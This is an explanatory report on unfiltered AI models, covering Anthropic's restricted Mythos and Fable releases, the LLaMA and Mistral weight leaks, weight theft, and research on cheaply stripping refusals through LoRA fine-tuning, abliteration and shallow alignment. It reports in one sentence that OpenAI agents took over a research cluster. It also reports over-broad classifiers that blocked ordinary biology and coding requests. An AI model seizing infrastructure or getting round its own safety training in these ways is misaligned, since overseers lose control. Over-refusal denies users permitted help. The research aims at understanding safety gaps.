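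On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. DW reported that Lutnick had made this conditional on promises from Anthropic, including one to proactively detect and address security risks.

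A US order cut off customers worldwide from two closed models. However, Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, found that some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, still had the preview version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency had lost access.

### The dispute with the Department of War

Commentators often describe Anthropic's earlier dispute with the US Department of War as a demand for an unfiltered model. Early in 2026 the department wanted its contract to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

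As far as is publicly known, the department asked for different terms of use, not for a model without safety training. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic itself called the two exceptions "safeguards". But removing a clause from a contract doesn't change the model's weights, so the model might still refuse a task that the contract allows. A developer can also reduce a model's refusals while still restricting its use. In 2025 Anthropic had announced versions of Claude for national-security customers that refused less when handling classified material, and it kept restrictions on what those customers could do with them.

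### Complaints about refusals

The public got the cautious version of Fable 5, and many users disliked it. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the classifiers would catch harmless requests, and said they would affect under 5% of sessions on average. But the model handed over most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would run into the safeguards constantly even if a programmer might never notice them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

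AI researchers had a different complaint, about the safeguard against building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported the day after launch that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, had told readers that losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion is appalling". Some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. By 11 June Anthropic had changed this safeguard so that it triggered the same fallback as the others and notified the user.

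For a time, the new classifier in July flagged even more ordinary coding. Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets any user look for flaws in source code. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is plausible if most of the earlier blocks were mistakes, but it is the company's own assessment.

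Anthropic never claimed that the safeguards were unbreakable. Before the launch of Fable 5, outsiders in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic aims to make such jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

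### Who gains from restricted access

Defenders have a good case for access to these models. A classifier strict enough to stop criminals also stops the people repairing the damage, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's developer, Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searching for flaws. He is not neutral, because Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, but his team does have to fix the bugs.

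How much others lose by being excluded is less clear. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. A defender with the weaker model would be somewhat behind but could still find many flaws. The gap may be wider for unpublished flaws. Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm that found one in six of its confirmed Mythos discoveries had been missed by every other leading model it tried.

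The more serious objection concerns the choice of members. Project Glasswing at first included no Indian organisations, and Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India, but did not name the Indian ones. That same month, a single American official could decide which organisations were on the list. Whatever they think of Anthropic's vetting, governments and companies outside the United States have reason to dislike depending on a defence that the American government can withdraw.

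Tiered access also depends on keeping the weights secure, because a company can't revoke access from someone who has stolen them. Anthropic's security is meant to stop most thieves, but the company warned in June that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority.

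## The LLaMA leak and what a base model allows

A customer who uses Mythos 5 never holds a copy of it. In early 2023 Meta was less restrictive with a family of models called LLaMA and gave the weights to applicants it had vetted. About a week after the announcement, anyone could download LLaMA from a public file-sharing network.

### From approved researchers to everyone

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, presented models in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Academics and people in government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access. Meta decided case by case and licensed the models only for non-commercial use. It wanted to help researchers without large computing budgets study how such models work and reduce problems such as bias and invented facts.

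All four were base models, so Meta had not trained them to refuse anything. They were also strong for their time. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on standard tests.

On Friday 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. People who download a file through BitTorrent can pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to switch off. Someone also proposed adding the link to the documentation on Meta's code page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the incident the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

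LLaMA could run on a phone. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, noted that by 13 March somebody had it working on one at 26 seconds per token. A day later, somebody else had an older phone producing a token every second.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told journalists that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of sharing models. It also sent takedown requests. Hugging Face removed copies of the model. On 20 March, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub took down the project and other users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total.

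All this made LLaMA harder to find for a while, but Meta had no way to recall or disable the copies already downloaded. The licence restrained only people who chose to respect it. Takedown notices work on websites whose owners can be made to comply, but by March many copies were on private disks. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

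In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a US Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money. They took this as a sign that Meta had done little to restrict the model, which was true, although base models normally behave this way.

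The senators suspected that Meta had known all along that LLaMA would spread, and they put "leak" in quotation marks. Fortune (2023) reported after the leak that Meta would continue its open research. In July, Meta released Llama 2, including the base versions, for anyone to download.

The LLaMA leak is good evidence against giving many outsiders complete copies of a model and relying on their promises to keep it private. It has little bearing on models that never leave the developer's servers.

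### The Mistral leak

The French company Mistral had a similar leak, on a smaller scale, in January 2024. Around the 28th, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model did so well on common tests that people began to guess where it had come from. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model (Dataconomy, 2024).

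The leaked copy was quantised, which means its weights were stored with fewer digits so that the model would fit on cheaper machines. Users soon produced an unquantised version, according to a researcher quoted by VentureBeat. The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may help a company find out who leaked a file but doesn't stop the file from working.

Mistral seems to have made little effort to get its model back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. Mensch said the model was old and the company had made good progress since, but in most early tests the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time.

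In both cases the weights got out through people outside the company. Mistral had given its customer a copy, and Meta had given copies to researchers, although Meta did not identify the person who leaked LLaMA. Vetting reduces the chance that any one recipient will leak a model, but the risk grows with every recipient, and a single leak can make the weights public.

### What the holder of a base model can do

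Mensch also explained that Mistral had made the leaked model so quickly by retraining Llama 2, so its product started from another company's published weights. This is the most general use of a base model. The holder gets the result of the expensive stage of training and can train it further for any purpose they like.

Someone who has a base model may not need to train it to get an assistant. If a prompt begins with several questions followed by helpful answers, the most likely continuation of the next question is another helpful answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used this to turn base models into fairly good assistants without changing their weights. The person who has the model can also choose examples in which the assistant never declines.

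Prompting a base model this way uses some of the space available for each conversation and gives less dependable results than a model trained to be an assistant. Most people who want an assistant therefore fine-tune the base model. Ten days after the leak, a team at Stanford University showed that this could be done cheaply.

### Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wanted an assistant that academics could study, since the good ones all belonged to companies. They needed a strong base model, which LLaMA now supplied, and thousands of instructions with good answers, which are slow and expensive to write by hand.

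They got around the second obstacle by having another model do most of the writing. Starting from 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 similar pairs for under $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these for three hours on eight high-end processors, which would cost less than $100 to rent.

In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 89 times. This is limited evidence, because the test covered single requests such as writing an email, and the judges had built one of the two models. Alpaca also made a lot of things up, and gave Tanzania's former capital as its current one. Still, a university team had spent under $600 to make a model that resembled a commercial assistant, at least in short exchanges.

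Alpaca's makers were not trying to build an unfiltered model. They forbade commercial use partly because, they said, they had not designed adequate safety measures. Their public demo used a content filter from OpenAI and watermarked its answers. They soon closed it, citing hosting costs and an inadequate filter. By then they had published the training data and method, and had acknowledged that people who trained their own version could avoid the filter and watermarks.

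A few days before Alpaca appeared, CyberScoop wrote that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would require "a fair amount of technical skill". That was reasonable at the time, but published code and data reduce the skill required, because the next person only has to repeat the work.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

Two months later, researchers at Meta and several universities asked how much instruction data a good assistant needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the remaining 50 from an existing collection. They chose varied questions but kept the answers in a consistent, helpful style.

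The researchers gave LIMA and five other models 300 test requests and had crowd workers compare the answers. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Google's Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a version of Alpaca of the same size that had been fine-tuned on 52 times as many examples. GPT-4 was clearly the better model overall, but OpenAI and Google had put far more work into training their models after pretraining than LIMA's developers had.

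"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training, because the model is learning little that is new.

LIMA also had some safety training. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples showed the assistant wholly or partly declining a nasty request and explaining why. LIMA answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but on only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The 13 examples had taught it some caution, mostly where the bad intent was obvious. A builder who didn't want that caution could have left them out.

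Together, Alpaca and LIMA showed that anyone with a base model can cheaply build an assistant that was never trained to refuse. The assistant might still refuse occasionally, because its pretraining text includes people refusing things, and because any training data written by another assistant may contain some of that assistant's refusals.

### How much of instruction training is style?

The LIMA hypothesis appealed to many people, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* seemed to support it. The paper compared the tokens that base models and their instruction-trained versions were likely to produce next. Both usually gave the highest probability to the same token, and the differences were often stylistic, including the disclaimers that assistants add for safety.

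However, most of this early evidence came from chat, where a pleasant style counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tasks with right and wrong answers, such as school mathematics and coding. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, and found that scores followed a power law:

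$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here *P* is the model's score, *D* the number of examples, and *b* a constant that depends on the model and the task. If *b* were 4, for example, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. Improvement slows but continues past a few hundred examples, where the hypothesis would suggest it stops.

The researchers also sorted the mistakes by type. With 100 examples, the models had mostly learned the expected format, but their reasoning kept improving with more, so a model can appear fully trained long before it does the task well.

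The team fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o was asked which answers it preferred, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the other copy's almost never. Claims that a cheap assistant equals an expensive one should therefore be treated with caution if they rest on which answers judges preferred. This objection partly applies to LIMA's own results, although LIMA relied mainly on human judges and on more conversational requests.

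Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best, and that seems right for abilities such as mathematics. But their result is less discouraging than it may sound for someone building an unfiltered assistant, because the model that was better at mathematics also needed only 1,000 examples. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The researchers also found that a better base model stayed better after fine-tuning, at every amount of data they tried, so the builder's results depend heavily on someone else's pretraining.

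Refusals may be one of the more superficial parts of alignment training. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to distinguish between what a model gains from restyling its output and what it gains from deeper changes. The researchers added only the restyling to a base model and compared it with the fully trained version on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. Restyling accounted for much of the difference, especially in safety and toxicity, but not all of it. This fits with how easily people can undo safety training in finished models such as Llama 2.

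### What a small dataset does not supply

Since 2023, developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning not only to make answers polite but also to teach models to reason and work as agents. They give a model problems whose results a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, some of them hundreds of steps long, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. The model thus practices noticing mistakes, abandoning bad approaches and using tools, which it can't do by training on a thousand polished answers that show only what a good result looks like.

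Computing time gives some idea of the gap. Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 processor-hours, while the roughly nine days of training that followed Olmo 3's base model took at most 220,000. The comparison is rough, since Olmo 3 is a bigger model and its developer was training it for many more purposes. The leading companies also have private collections of tasks that an outsider can't simply download.

So Alpaca's $600 bought an assistant that could handle short requests about as well as a model from 2022, not an unfiltered rival to today's best models. Repeating the exercise with a recent base model would produce a much better assistant, partly because developers now put worked reasoning into the later stages of pretraining. Training on a stronger model's answers could add more skill. The assistant would probably still fall well short of today's best models on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting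 a flaw in a large program. The experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues also suggest this, but they used only training on examples, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning would add.

This makes finished models more attractive than base models to anyone who wants current abilities without refusals, because the developers have already paid for the reinforcement learning and only the refusals have to be removed. Anyone can download the weights if the developer has published them; otherwise, someone would have to steal them.

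### Stealing the weights

The standard work on protecting model weights is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation. It describes the weights as the product of all a developer's investments in data, algorithms and computing. A thief who gets the weights can use them without making those investments.

The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. For each, it gives an estimate of how feasible the attack would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The attacks are grouped into nine categories, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. One is running unauthorised code on the developer's systems, through flaws that are already public or that nobody else knows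 about. Another is using stolen or compromised credentials. Others involve no hacking in the usual sense, such as getting into a building or bribing an employee. A developer has to defend against all of them, because any one that works could be enough to steal the weights.

The report then defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
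|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are more useful than a simple "secure" or "not secure" because a company might reasonably be confident of stopping criminals but still expect to fail against a state that had made stealing its weights a priority. Insiders belong in the third row because they start with access that an outsider has to gain. An AI agent running inside a company may have a similar advantage, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when its agents took over one of its research clusters.

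Where the companies stand on this scale is mostly guesswork. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers had roughly completed level 2 and were working towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but noted that none of this was publicly stated. This is one informed person's opinion, and the companies' security work has presumably progressed since.

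Anthropic's June 2026 warning about determined, highly sophisticated states is more useful because it comes from the company itself. It does not use RAND's numbered levels, but it implies that Anthropic has not reached level 5. Only a thorough outside test could establish that the company has fully reached level 3 or 4.

As far as is publicly known, no developer has confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier model. LLaMA and the Mistral model are the best-known confirmed leaks, and neither involved a break-in.

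This is only moderately reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might not notice a theft, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A state that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to announce it and good reasons not to share it. Such a theft would be serious, but the public would get access to an unfiltered model only if the thief published the weights, as somebody did with LLaMA.

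## Llama 2 and Llama 3: the cost of undoing safety training

Meta published the weights of Llama 2-Chat, the finished assistant, in July 2023, so nobody had to steal them. By the end of October, a team of three had trained away the model's refusals for under $200. A similar experiment on Llama 3 the next year cost less than $3. Both results hold up, but the prices leave out some costs, and the percentages quoted with them measure less than they seem to.

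### Llama 2 for under $200

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) generated a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. They then used LoRA on a single graphics card to fine-tune all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) on this data. A budget of $200 covered both generating the data and renting the card.

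They first tested the 70-billion-parameter model on AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. Meta's version refused nearly all, and the modified version refused 5. But AdvBench is repetitive, with about two dozen slightly reworded requests for how to make a bomb, and few of its instructions concern large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. The team therefore wrote a second test, RefusalBench, with 783 requests in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and misinformation. Meta's model refused 744 of these, or 95%, and the modified model refused 5, or 0.6%.

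The team had left an eighth category, copyright, out of the training data. Counting its 103 requests raised the modified model's refusal rate to only 1.9%, so the model had mostly stopped refusing in general, even on a subject it wasn't trained on.

Users could already get past some of Llama 2-Chat's refusals by careful wording, so the team also compared the models under a simple jailbreak. Meta's models still refused 35% to 55% of the AdvBench instructions, while the modified 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models refused none. Fine-tuning therefore removed many refusals that the jailbreak alone did not.

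The modified model did about as well as the original on two general tests. Its score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. The team modified Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in the same way, and it lost less than one point on each test.

Lermen and colleagues kept the modified weights, the dataset and the details of their method private. They also pointed out that Meta, in its long account of Llama 2's safety training, never considers that someone might fine-tune that training away.

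### Llama 3 for under $2.50

Two of the three worked at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. In July 2024 a colleague there applied the same approach to Meta's newer models. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports removing the refusals of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 5 minutes on one GPU, for under $0.50, and those of the 70-billion version in 45 minutes, for under $2.50. Removing the smaller model's refusals on a free cloud service took half an hour. By comparison, Volkov estimates that pretraining the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is about the size of the larger model, took more than 100 GPU-years.

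The training produces an add-on file of under 100 megabytes that removes the refusals, and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can apply it without doing any training. The file is over a thousand times smaller than the full 70-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. One person can therefore pay for the training and share the result with everybody else. People outside Palisade were already doing something similar, and had published a good stripped version of the large Llama 3 within 20 days.

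Volkov describes the processor time needed to undo safety training as falling from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is weak because it is scaled up from the time spent on Alpaca, which dates from 2023 and started from a base model with no safety training to remove. The comparison also holds the model's exam score constant, so it sets a 65-billion-parameter model at the start against an 8-billion-parameter one at the end. Much of the saving came from smaller models reaching the same score. Even so, the drop from tens of hours to minutes in a year is large, and Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

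### How LoRA keeps the update small

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every number in every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix *W* as it is and training two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

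If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small. Take a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a typical size in a model with 70 billion parameters, and a rank of 8:

$$\text{full matrix: } 8{,}192 \times 8{,}192 = 67{,}108{,}864$$

$$B \text{ and } A \text{ together: } (8{,}192 \times 8) + (8 \times 8{,}192) = 131{,}072$$

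Here, LoRA trains a pair of small matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, one for every 512 in the original matrix. At two bytes per number, the pair takes up about a quarter of a megabyte, so a 100-megabyte file could hold more than 300 such pairs.

The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so it can change any entry, but it can't change them all independently because every change has to be a combination of eight patterns. Hu and colleagues guessed that this limit would rarely matter, since adapting a trained model mostly means using what it has already learned in a different way. When they tried it on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices 12,288 wide.

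Training with LoRA also takes less memory, because the training program keeps extra running totals only for the numbers it changes. For GPT-3, this cut memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the saved result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the user can add *BA* to *W*, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Lermen and colleagues saved more memory by quantising the frozen weights. At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes, which fits on one large data-centre card.

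This explains why a small update is cheap to train, but not why it is enough to remove the safety training Meta had put so much work into. Two studies from 2024 offer explanations.

### One direction for refusal

At each layer of a model, the activations form a list of thousands of numbers. Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, this list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space, so that moving the point in that direction makes the model behave as if the concept were more present.

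Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in each model they found that one direction of difference between the two largely controlled refusal.

To test this, they erased that direction from the models' activations, and the models complied with most of 100 harmful requests they had almost always refused before. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The tests show that refusal depends on this direction and that adding it is enough to cause a refusal.

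The team then made the erasure permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model could produce activity along that direction. This technique, now called abliteration, cost under $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike fine-tuning, it needs only harmful requests, not examples of harmful answers.

The results varied between models. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2-Chat 70B gave harmful answers 4.4% of the time with Meta's standard safety instructions at the start of the conversation and 62.9% of the time without them. The edited Qwen 72B, from Alibaba, scored just under 80% either way. People running their own copy choose its instructions, so the higher figure for Llama 2 is the relevant one, but it is well short of what fine-tuning achieved on other tests. The technique has worked better on newer models. In 2025 a team at FAR.AI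 applied it to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the edited models complied with at least 98% of dangerous requests about biology.

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for larger models or for the leading closed ones. They were also unsure whether the direction represents refusal itself or something else, such as "danger".

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two later studies, both from 2025, that complicate the picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model whose refusals have been suppressed may still represent a request as harmful even when it doesn't decline it.

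Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, also studied how models decline requests that are too vague, that exceed their abilities or that treat them as a person with a body. Each type of refusal had its own direction, but adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every type. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the other kinds of request. A model stripped of its safety refusals may therefore still say that it can't see a picture or needs more information.

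The phrase "a single direction" oversimplifies how models refuse, but it is closer to the truth about how little someone has to change to stop them refusing on safety grounds.

### The first words of a reply

The second explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

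These openings account for most of the model's safe behavior. When the researchers gave the same instructions to the base version of the model, it produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answer with the words "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model given the start of one can continue it and appear safe.

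Meta's training seems to have taken this shortcut. The researchers measured how much the base and safety-tuned models' predictions differed at each token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, so once an answer was past its opening, the safety-tuned model continued it much as the base model would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to over 50%.

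Qi and colleagues attribute this to how developers train models. The people who write demonstrations refuse from the first word, and they don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for the missing examples, because it scores only answers the model writes itself. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

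Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly because most of the change is needed in the first few words of an answer. When researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on a small harmful dataset, its predictions changed most for the opening tokens. The share of its answers to the test instructions that were harmful rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

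Newer safety training can affect more of a reply than its opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a standard method still faded after the opening, while its own method suppressed harmful text almost three times as strongly in the middle of a reply. This makes it harder to bypass refusals by supplying the start of a reply, but it doesn't by itself show that the training would survive fine-tuning.

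Qi's and Arditi's findings fit together reasonably well. Whether a model refuses appears to be determined early in its answer, and a simple internal signal largely controls the outcome. Neither study shows that LoRA removes refusals by suppressing this signal, though that would be a natural explanation.

### What the prices leave out

Volkov's $2.50 covers only the rental of a processor. For training data, he used two datasets that colleagues had made for earlier projects, including the one Lermen and colleagues had generated as part of their $200. The $200 is therefore roughly what it cost to start with nothing but the model, while the $2.50 is what it cost to undo the safety training of one more model when the data already existed.

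Neither price includes anyone's time. *Badllama 3* was the third in a series, so Palisade already knew which methods were suitable. A beginner would have to learn the software, check the results and probably throw away some failed runs. Even the FAR.AI researchers, who specialise in this work, couldn't produce a good abliterated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and abliteration failed altogether on the smallest Qwen model.

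These omissions don't change the conclusion much. If data, mistakes and testing multiplied Volkov's figure by 100, the total would be $250, which many individuals could afford. Expertise is the more serious obstacle, but only the first person needs it. Everyone else can use that person's add-on file or download a model whose safety training has already been removed.

### Counting refusals and successful attacks

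The easiest way to measure refusals is to search each answer for typical phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Lermen and colleagues did this, and for the modified 70-billion-parameter model on RefusalBench they also had a person read all 886 answers and added any refusals the search had missed. The check was worthwhile because a phrase search misses refusals in unusual words and counts nonsense as compliance. It can also count an answer as a refusal when the model says "As an AI, I advise against this" and then helps anyway.

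Arditi and colleagues therefore reported two scores, one from matching phrases and the other from a model trained to detect harmful content. The second score is closer to what people care about, but it depends on how well that model detects harmful content.

Many studies report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful requests that a classifier judges to have produced the forbidden behaviour:

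$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{clf}(c_i, b_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of requests, *c<sub>i</sub>* the model's answer to one of them, *b<sub>i</sub>* the behaviour the request was meant to produce, and clf a classifier that returns 1 if the answer matches the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Volkov counted 11 versions of this measure in the literature, with different requests and classifiers, so a model that scores 80% in one paper may score 60% in another.

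The name is also misleading because HarmBench counts a success when the model attempts a harmful request, even if, for example, the malware it writes doesn't run. On that test, fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's success rate from 7% to 96% on chemical and biological requests and from 39% to 100% on cybercrime. These large increases show that the model became more willing to try, but not that any of its answers would have worked.

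Copyright is the only HarmBench category in which an answer has to be correct to count as a success, because the model must reproduce the requested text. Removing the refusals by fine-tuning did not raise the success rate in this category. The rate went from 33% to 32% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 27% to 17% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Copyright is an unusual test, though, since success depends on whether the model has memorised a particular passage.

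### What multiple-choice tests can miss

Claims that a model keeps its abilities after losing its refusals rest largely on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. These tests are easy to score and show whether the model still has its knowledge, but a model that chooses the right answers can still write poor explanations.

Volkov's fine-tuned models lost little performance on most of his tests, and he describes the loss as minimal. But their scores fell more on school mathematics problems, which take several steps to solve, from 76% to 68% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 87% for the 70-billion-parameter model. He used shortened versions of the tests, so chance may account for part of this. Abliteration did less harm, lowering the small model's score by about five points and leaving the large model's unchanged. Arditi and colleagues also found that abliteration left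 most scores unchanged, but every model they reported did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They suspected that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models are trained to decline.

A similar problem affects tests of dangerous knowledge. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options and put each question several times to two 8-billion-parameter models, a Llama and a Qwen. Without the options, the Llama model refused some questions most of the time. With the options, it hardly ever refused those same questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as the questions it never refused.

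The researchers found part of the reason in the models' internal activity. When Llama was given open questions it tended to refuse, its activity was about three times as closely aligned with the refusal direction as when it was given multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Having to choose a letter seems to lead the model to answer before a refusal can develop. The evidence from Qwen was much weaker.

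A WMDP score is therefore little help in predicting whether a model would refuse a real request. If the score stays the same after someone removes the refusals, that shows only that the model's factual knowledge is intact. Researchers who want to know what a model can do without its refusals have to measure its knowledge, its willingness and the quality of its writing separately.

### Larger models and the safety gap

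*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by the FAR.AI team whose work on abliteration is discussed above, did this for Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous ability between a model as released and the same model without its refusals.

Nobody has published a test with real questions about making weapons and expert answers, and publishing one would be dangerous. The team therefore multiplied two other measurements:

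$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, calculated from the probabilities it gave to each answer letter so that a refusal couldn't affect the score. Compliance is the share of openly harmful questions that the model tried to answer. Another model also judged the quality of the tested model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The table gives the biology results for Llama before and after fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples.

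| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Quality on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
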